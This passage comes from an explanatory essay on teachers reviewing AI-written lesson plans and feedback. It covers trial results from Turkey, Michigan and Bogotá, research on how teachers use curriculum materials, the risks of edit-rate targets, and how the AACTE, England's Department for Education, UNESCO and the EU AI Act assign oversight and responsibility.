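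After a session with the AI, students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The uncertainty range for this 5.5-percentage-point difference is −1.4 to 12.4, so the AI's advantage is likely but not certain. The two groups did about equally well on their second attempt at the question that had led to the tutoring (93.0% and 91.2%).

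Mistakes in ready-made drafts are easier to fix in live chat than in essay comments, because the tutor sees the student's reply and can correct a poor message in the next one. Someone who comments on an essay may never learn that the student misunderstood.

None of the three trials isolates the effect of leaving the box empty. To do that, researchers would have to give some reviewers a box already filled with the AI's comments and others an empty box with the same comments beside it. Comparing the Michigan and Eedi trials can't replace such a test because they differ in almost everything else.

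### Why the two trials seem to disagree

| | Turkey | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Preparing lessons, exercises and exams | Commenting on two set essays |
| Standard for judging a draft | The curriculum and the teacher's own aims | A rubric of about 35 items |
| Training | One hour with the tool | A semester-long course on feedback, plus weekly meetings |
| What the AI provided | A complete draft | Suggestions next to an empty box |
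| Effects on students | Motivation, confidence and exam results | Revisions and a later test |

The trials disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The Michigan researchers didn't ask students about their motivation, and the Turkish trial didn't assess the quality of any work that students revised. Test scores are the closest the trials come to a shared outcome, and neither trial found a clear average change in them. A tool might both improve students' essays and make the course less interesting, and neither trial would have detected both effects.

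The task probably matters as well. An assistant in Michigan can check a comment on one rubric item against a few highlighted sentences. A teacher judging a lesson plan has to decide, without a list of right answers, whether the examples, the order of the activities and the difficulty suit a class. The Michigan assistants were also well prepared for their narrower task, since all had earned an A or A+ in the course and trained for a semester in giving feedback.

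Walker and colleagues report that earlier trials of live suggestions to tutors found the largest benefits among less experienced and lower-rated tutors, whereas in Turkey the students of lower-performing teachers were worse off. They suggest that the results may differ because the tools produce different things, which take different amounts of expertise to judge. This is plausible, because checking whether one suggested reply makes sense is easier than finding what is wrong with a whole unit of lessons.

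*Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports more encouraging early results from a trial in low-income public schools in Bogotá, Colombia. Mathematics teachers received an AI planning tool called ShaIA. Before it writes a plan, the teacher describes the class by choosing 10 to 15 factors from a list of 35 and selects teaching strategies to match. Teachers also had access to far more training than those in Turkey, including an introductory session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars.

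About three months after the trial began, students in schools with the tool scored roughly 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics, or 0.4 in a less reliable comparison. These results are fragile. They come from only 29 of the 158 schools, and the researchers did not choose those 29 at random. Only eight of them were in groups that allowed the planned comparison between schools with and without the tool. The training also promoted a particular way of teaching, which might have helped without any AI. If the final results confirm the gain, lesson planning with AI can't be harmful in itself, and one possible explanation would be that teachers helped shape the drafts.

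An older English trial gives another reason to be cautious about blaming lesson planning. The Education Endowment Foundation's 2024 trial tested ChatGPT for preparing science lessons, and Pedro writes that it suggested teachers could use AI for this without a loss of quality. But students can find a well-made worksheet dull, so the quality of the materials wouldn't reveal the loss of motivation that the Turkish researchers found. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since 2024.

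### Longer feedback and shorter comments

Teachers on Tutoria tended to shorten the drafts they edited, while the Michigan students revised better after receiving almost twice as many words. These findings are compatible because the Michigan figure covers all the feedback on an essay. The Michigan assistants who had AI suggestions trimmed some comments but sent many more. On first drafts, they averaged 10.5 comments on the first essay and 15.1 on the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without the suggestions. If the word counts are for the same drafts, each comment averaged about 23 words with the AI and 22 without.

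Feedback written with the AI was longer but addressed only slightly more of the rubric, 19.5% compared with 16.5% without it, a difference of about one item per essay. Much of the added length was probably detail and encouragement. Two experts compared 50 pairs of comments on the same rubric items and found that those from the AI group more often acknowledged what the student had already done and referred to the student's own example. For instance, one comment from the AI group asked what would happen if insulin, the subject of the student's essay, sold at its marginal cost. The matching comment from the other group told the student to think about the solutions discussed in class.

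Shortening feedback may do no harm if the teacher cuts praise or repetition but keeps the part that tells the student what to work on. The weak link between AI-written compliments and revisions is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Students' reasons for reading the feedback also matter. The Michigan students had a final draft to hand in and could use every comment, whereas a student who gets a comment on a finished short answer may have nothing left to do with it.

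### The same draft with and without edits

Neither the Turkish trial nor the Michigan one compared students who received an unedited AI draft with students who received the same draft after a teacher edited it. The Turkish researchers compared access to a tool with no access, and didn't know which materials teachers had changed. In Michigan, every comment went through an assistant. The Eedi trial also had no group of students who chatted with the AI unsupervised.

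Indirect evidence about the missing comparison is mixed. The FeedbackWriter paper cites a study in which students who didn't know who had written the feedback on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments but less than 20% of their instructors'. But Walker and colleagues found that students who receive AI-generated feedback can do as well as or better than those who receive it from educators.

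The Michigan researchers argue that AI feedback with human review might be better than AI feedback alone, partly because assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgments and edited 806 comments. These figures show that trained assistants often wanted something different from what the AI had produced, but not whether their changes helped students revise better.

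## Professional judgment in the arguments and in the rules

Teachers were changing other people's materials long before AI. Researchers studying textbooks had examined what those changes show about a teacher's skill, and their findings are relevant to what schools and governments now ask of teachers who check AI drafts.

### How teachers used textbooks

In *The Teacher-Tool Relationship*, Brown (2009) compares teachers to musicians, since two teachers can teach the same chapter differently, just as two performers can play the same song differently. He describes three ways of using curriculum materials. Teachers offload when they follow the materials closely, adapt when they modify them to suit their goals, and improvise when they teach on the spot with little guidance from them. A single lesson can include all three. A teacher might have the class read the textbook's explanation of fractions,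 swap its exercise about pounds and ounces for one about pizza, and then spend ten minutes on an unplanned question.

Brown doesn't rank these ways of using materials. A novice may offload by following a script because they don't understand the subject well, and an expert may offload by handing out a worksheet that serves their purpose and leaves them free to walk around and help students. For Brown, the skill is pedagogical design capacity, his term for the ability to see what the available materials make possible and to build lessons from them that achieve the teacher's goals. In his earlier research, two teachers with similar knowledge and materials taught differently, while others taught in similar ways despite different resources. Researchers still had no good measure of this capacity.

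In a 2005 review of research on mathematics curricula, Janine Remillard described curriculum use as a relationship that the teacher and the text both shape. Brown draws on her work in his account of how teachers interpret materials, reconcile them with their own goals and keep adjusting for their students. The lesson students get can therefore differ a good deal from the one on paper. Amador, in *Mathematics Pedagogical Design Capacity*, looks at teachers' planning and teaching separately because their use of materials can change between the two, and a platform that logs edits to AI drafts records only the planning.

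### Material with no author behind it

A textbook's author chose each example for a reason, which the teacher's guide sometimes gives. The publisher can correct mistakes in the next edition. Teachers who use the book for years learn which exercises don't work, and Brown had some evidence that design capacity grows with this kind of familiarity. A new AI draft has no earlier users. If a second teacher asks for the same lesson, the model may write a different one, so a mistake that one teacher finds may not appear in the other's draft.

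A teacher can ask the model to explain its choices, but the explanation is also AI output that the teacher has to judge. Pearson and Monaco (2026), in *Preparing Educators for AI-Supported Instructional Planning*, warn that asking a system to criticise its own answer may turn up useful objections but isn't independent verification. They wrote the guide for the Council for the Accreditation of Educator Preparation (CAEP), which accredits teacher-training programmes in the United States. They also say an AI-written lesson isn't a neutral starting point, because it may rest on a weak theory of learning or only match the wording of a curriculum standard.

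The contrast with textbooks is easy to overstate. Textbooks contain errors too, and nobody takes responsibility for many of the worksheets that teachers download. Someone who uses one model all year will learn what to expect from it, at least until an update changes it. Curated plans like those in Karnataka have some of a textbook's advantages, since experienced teachers have read them and many classrooms use the same version. The difference is greatest for a draft that a teacher generates alone, because that teacher may be the only person who checks it.

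### Light editing as a division of labour

If most drafts are sound, a teacher who edits few of them may be using their time well. Borchers and colleagues read the Tutoria records partly in this way, suggesting that it may be unrealistic to expect busy teachers to monitor everything an AI system does. They draw on hybrid adaptivity, which Holstein, Aleven and Rummel set out in 2020, in which the teacher and the system share responsibility for moment-to-moment teaching decisions. The teacher steps in when the system's output conflicts with good teaching or with the situation in the class.

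Brown's expert with the worksheet works like this. A teacher who followed some of the advice in the American Association of Colleges for Teacher Education (AACTE)'s *AI Framework for Educator Preparation* (2026) would do the same. AACTE suggests using AI to draft lesson templates or produce versions of a text at several reading levels. Teachers could then give more attention to students' misconceptions and to their relationships with students.

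The arrangement depends on teachers stepping in at the right places. Suppose a teacher has 120 comments to send, 12 of them faulty, and time to check 30. If they pick the 30 at random, they will come across 3 faulty ones on average. If they pick comments on partly correct answers, and 9 of the 12 faulty ones are among those, they will come across all 9. Tutoria's records don't show which of these cases its teachers are closer to.

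Teachers will never correct some faults, such as a tendency to praise certain groups of students more, because they don't show in any single comment. Borchers and colleagues argue that because most feedback reaches students unchanged, evaluations that assume teachers routinely correct drafts underestimate the effects of biased, wordy or poorly designed ones. A division of labour is therefore defensible only if someone else, probably the vendor, tests the feedback that teachers don't read.

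### Planning as the thinking itself

Kirschner objects to treating lesson preparation as clerical work that a teacher can hand over. While planning, teachers choose examples, anticipate misconceptions, put explanations in order and work out what their students already know. He argues that this is how they come to understand the content and their students. A finished draft already contains these decisions, and someone who edits it may never think about the alternatives.

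A teacher who plans a lesson from scratch on why puddles disappear has to ask what ten-year-olds believe about boiling. If the teacher instead starts from a draft that opens with a diagram of the water cycle, they may tidy up the diagram, add a local river and not discover the pupils' misconception about boiling until class. Even if every edit improved the draft, the teacher would still be less prepared. Pearson and Monaco raise the related concerns that asking a model to "generate a lesson" collapses several professional decisions into one request, that an early suggestion may anchor a teacher's later thinking, and that repeated reliance may weaken confidence in planning without AI.

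Kirschner, however, extends his objection beyond AI to teacher editions of textbooks and to plans from a colleague who has already done the groundwork. Most teachers have long used such materials, and Brown describes teachers who think hard about materials they didn't write, so using other people's plans doesn't always remove the thinking. A teacher who has taught evaporation fifteen times has also done much of the thinking already. The drop in motivation among students in the Turkish trial fits Kirschner's explanation, but the researchers didn't measure how much thought teachers gave to their lessons.

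The order of work may matter more than who writes the text. A teacher can work out the lesson's purpose, the likely misconceptions and what evidence would show learning, and only then ask AI for something specific, such as five everyday cases of water evaporating well below 100 °C. Pearson and Monaco recommend limited requests of this kind. Kirschner would also let teachers use AI to suggest possibilities or comment on their proposals, as long as they evaluate the results. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether teachers will work this way when a single prompt could produce a complete lesson.

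The objection is weaker for feedback on short answers, where teachers do much of the thinking as they read what the student wrote. Teachers who use Tutoria tag each answer before they see a draft, so they form at least a rough judgment of their own. A tool that judged the answer for them would remove that step.

### What novices can't yet see

According to Mishra, expert teachers know when to stop prompting and start editing, but novices may not. He calls materials that have the form of good teaching without its substance "curriculum-shaped objects." For example, a lesson with clear objectives, a lively opening and a closing quiz looks complete even if the quiz tests something the lesson never taught. An experienced teacher would probably notice the gap, but a beginner who is still learning the curriculum might not.

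Mishra also describes an "expertise paradox". In research he discusses, people with more expertise put more mental effort into working with generative AI, because they questioned and restructured what it wrote. If the same is true of teachers, AI will make work easiest for those least able to judge the result. He argues that more training in writing prompts wouldn't solve this, because novices lack knowledge of the subject, the curriculum and the class. Novices acquire that knowledge partly by planning lessons and watching some fail, so a tool that spares them the planning may also slow their learning. Pearson and Monaco want trainees to be able to make an initial judgment without AI, and to work without it often enough to keep that ability.

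A fair test would compare the AI-assisted lesson with what the novice would have taught otherwise. That might be a worksheet from the internet or a weak plan. A decent AI draft could be better than either, even unedited. Brown's novice who follows a script is acting sensibly if the script is good. The evidence from trials is mixed. Students of lower-performing teachers did worse in the Turkish trial, but live suggestions helped less experienced tutors most in earlier research. Mishra's argument also relies on interviews with teachers who had used AI and felt confident with it, and those interviews can't show how beginners compare.

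Novices may benefit more from an explanation of the material than from a more polished draft. Brown describes an online system that gave less experienced teachers ready-made lessons with notes on what each resource could and couldn't do, and why the developers had used it. Experts could search the collection and put together their own plans. A company that sells curated AI lessons could add similar notes, provided that the people writing them knew the reasons for each choice. Experienced teachers would sometimes need the notes too, for example when a longtime history teacher has to cover a geography class.

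### When the teacher's change is the mistake

Teachers can also make a sound draft worse. A teacher who believes the myth of learning styles might split a good reading task into a "visual" version and an "auditory" version, and the students who get the audio would lose practice in reading. In the log, this edit would look like a careful adaptation to the class.

Shortening carries a subtler risk because, as Borchers and colleagues write, cutting an explanation can also remove support that a student needs to make sense of an idea. Researchers on tutoring use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of giving students enough help that they don't get stuck, but not so much that they have nothing left to work out. Models tend to explain too much and give answers away, so cutting is often right. Students in one course that Borchers and colleagues cite found AI feedback helpful, but too much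 detail could distract them from the task.

A corrected comment on the puddle reads, "Evaporation happens at any temperature, because the fastest particles escape from the surface." A teacher cuts everything after the comma. The first half may be enough for a pupil who understands the science but used "boils" loosely. A pupil who believes that water has to be hot before it can disappear loses the explanation of why it doesn't have to be. Only someone who knows what a pupil believes can tell whether the cut helps that pupil.

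None of this shows that a model's judgments are better than a teacher's. A model trained on writing about education may well repeat the same myths, and it usually has less information about the student. There is also some evidence that teachers and models can complement each other. Borchers and colleagues cite a study of second-language writing in which students made greater gains in coherence and grammatical accuracy when they received both teacher and AI feedback. But receiving both is different from receiving an AI comment that a teacher has cut down, so the study doesn't show that edits help.

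A second teacher is a better safeguard against one teacher's false beliefs than a rule about how much to edit. Pearson and Monaco note that colleagues and specialists may notice errors, cultural assumptions and barriers for disabled students that an individual misses. Such review is practical for a shared unit of lessons but much less so for feedback, because few schools could provide a second reader for every comment.

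### Edit rates as targets

Brown's point about textbooks also applies to AI drafts. A teacher's edit rate does not measure their judgment, because both expert and struggling teachers may offload, using the draft largely as written, and a teacher who changes everything may improve the material or spoil it.

A school might still set a minimum number of edits as proof that teachers review drafts, or a maximum because it bought the tool to save time. The table shows how such a target could affect a teacher with 100 drafts.

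| Target | Faulty drafts | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Edit at least 30% | 10 | The teacher repairs all 10, then has to change 20 sound drafts |
| Edit at least 30% | 50 | The teacher repairs 30 and meets the target with 20 faulty drafts left |
| Edit no more than 10% | 20 | The teacher finds all 20 but has to send 10 of them anyway |
| Edit no more than 10% | 5 | The teacher reads nothing, sends all 5 and meets the target |

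Requiring a minimum number of edits encourages token changes, and setting a maximum penalizes teachers who read closely when the drafts are bad. Any fixed number would suit some drafts and not others. Karnataka's curators changed little in the English plans and almost everything in the Kannada ones, and both rates may have been about right. The appropriate rate would change again with a better model.

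A school can still use edit rates to decide where to ask questions. If a teacher has sent 500 drafts without changing a word, a head of department might want to know whether the tool suits that class unusually well or the teacher has stopped reading the drafts. Pearson and Monaco suggest that a teacher should be able to explain a plan without using the AI's output as the reason for it, say what they checked independently, and say what they will look for when they teach it. A department could discuss two or three lessons a term in this way. An articulate teacher might give a convincing account of a plan they had only skimmed, so these discussions work best alongside more direct evidence, such as whether the teacher catches planted errors.

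### Professional frameworks and government guidance

A rule can require that teachers be able to review AI output, or that they actually review it. AACTE's August 2026 framework covers both. AACTE says educators should keep the authority to accept, modify, reject or add to what AI produces. Trainees must also learn to "meticulously audit every output" for accuracy, sequence and fit with students' development before they use it, and programmes should train them to resist automation bias. AACTE holds educators accountable to learners, families, institutions and communities, so teachers are mainly responsible for any mistakes they miss.

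The framework is advice to training programmes and does not bind practising teachers. Sparks (2026), in *How Should AI Shape Teacher Education?*, notes that school districts still provide most of the AI training teachers get, so many practising teachers may never come across the framework. Deans for Impact (2026), a US organisation that works on teacher preparation, announced in the same month that it and TeachingWorks would set more detailed expectations for beginners by defining the competencies they need to use good instructional judgment with AI.

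AACTE's demand for an audit of every output is hard to reconcile with its hope that AI will lighten teachers' workload. If carefully checking one comment takes a minute, checking 120 takes two hours. Pearson and Monaco also want teachers to verify all AI output, but their rule is more workable because it gives particular attention to facts, calculations, quotations and whatever else matters most. The depth of review should match the stakes. A familiar, low-risk adaptation may need only a quick look from a colleague, while content outside the teacher's expertise may need a specialist. The final decision belongs to the person with formal responsibility, and trainees on school placements can't exceed the authority they have been given. CAEP does not require any of this for accreditation.

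In England, the Department for Education's policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, first published in March 2023 and updated in August 2025, takes a similar position. The 2025 text says that AI-written content "requires professional judgement to check for appropriateness and accuracy". The department therefore expects people to check the content, not just to have the chance to, but it doesn't prescribe a method or ask for a record. The person who produces the final document and their organisation, such as a school, are both responsible for its quality. Staff training materials from the Department for Education (2025), updated in May 2026, include the reasons for checking AI output.

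UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, advises governments and schools and can't impose duties on individual teachers. Pearson and Monaco count its 2023 guidance on generative AI among the international documents that link responsible use with human oversight, fairness and transparency. UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for teachers lists human accountability among the things teachers should understand. This makes checking part of what a competent teacher knows how to do, but it doesn't require teachers to check each draft. The European Commission's revised guidelines on AI for teachers and school leaders, which also deal with human oversight, are non-binding too, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*.

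### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them in use can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. An organisation that uses such a system, such as a school, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

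For schools, then, the Act mainly guarantees that a teacher can review the output, but it doesn't require anyone to read each item. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Four educational uses count as high-risk, according to the amended legal text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*:

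- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. Drafting lesson materials isn't on it, so a tool that only writes lesson plans, explanations or practice exercises should fall outside it. The guidelines don't give a lesson-planning tool as an example, but nothing in them contradicts this reading.

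Feedback and marking are more complicated. The Commission distinguishes formative assessment, which helps students improve as they learn, from summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification. The table applies the draft guidelines to some common tools.

| What the tool does | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Writes lesson plans or worksheets | No, since it is not a listed use |
| Comments on practice work that doesn't count towards a grade | No |
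| Proposes marks for a test that counts towards the final grade | Yes |
| Writes progress reports that the teacher uses to decide grades | Yes |
| Checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording | Exempt, because it improves work the teacher has already done |
| Calculates the average of a student's marks | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |

It is harder to tell whether a tool that writes an exam from scratch is exempt. The exam checker is exempt because it doesn't change the exam's content or difficulty, and that reason doesn't cover a tool that writes the questions. Preparatory tasks can also be exempt, so the tool's maker might argue that writing questions only prepares for the teacher's assessment. The draft guidelines don't settle this.

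The Act may also cover formative feedback, because it includes evaluations of learning outcomes that "steer the learning process", and a comment on practice work is supposed to do that. The Commission reads the clause as covering only evaluations that feed into a final decision about a student's education or career, but a court could read it more broadly. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

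The draft is clear that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so a company can't take a grading tool out of the high-risk class just by requiring a teacher to approve each mark. This should matter to vendors that advertise a "teacher in the loop". The teacher's role can help to show that a tool does only preparatory or procedural work. But a tool for one of the listed uses is always high-risk if it also profiles individual students, for instance by predicting their academic path from their personal data.

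None of these duties applies yet. The rules for educational systems on the list were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date.

### Who answers for an error

If a teacher sent the comment with the false statement about 100 °C, AACTE would hold the teacher accountable, and England's Department for Education would hold both the teacher and the school accountable. The AI Act's oversight duty wouldn't apply even after December 2027, because the comment doesn't count towards a grade. If the same tool had marked a final exam, the company would be responsible for making sure teachers could oversee the system properly, and the school for putting competent people in charge. Whether a family could claim compensation for a wrong mark would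 depend largely on national law.

Making the teacher responsible has an advantage, since the teacher is the last person who can stop an error, but the teacher may have had little chance to do so. If a school expects 120 AI-assisted comments a week and allows half an hour for them, the teacher has 15 seconds for each, which is enough to read a short comment once but not to fix it. An error that gets through under those conditions is partly the result of the school's timetable. Holding teachers responsible is also fairer if they can decline the tool. AACTE recommends that programmes recognise a right to refuse specific AI systems on reasonable grounds, where feasible, and Pearson and Monaco treat a decision not to use AI as part of professional responsibility.

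Vendors are responsible for the faults that no teacher can find. AACTE wants developers to publish peer-reviewed evidence that their systems are safe, valid and effective, and would keep systems without such evidence out of education. A teacher can reasonably be held responsible for a false sentence in a comment they had time to read, but not for a bias that shows up only across hundreds of comments.
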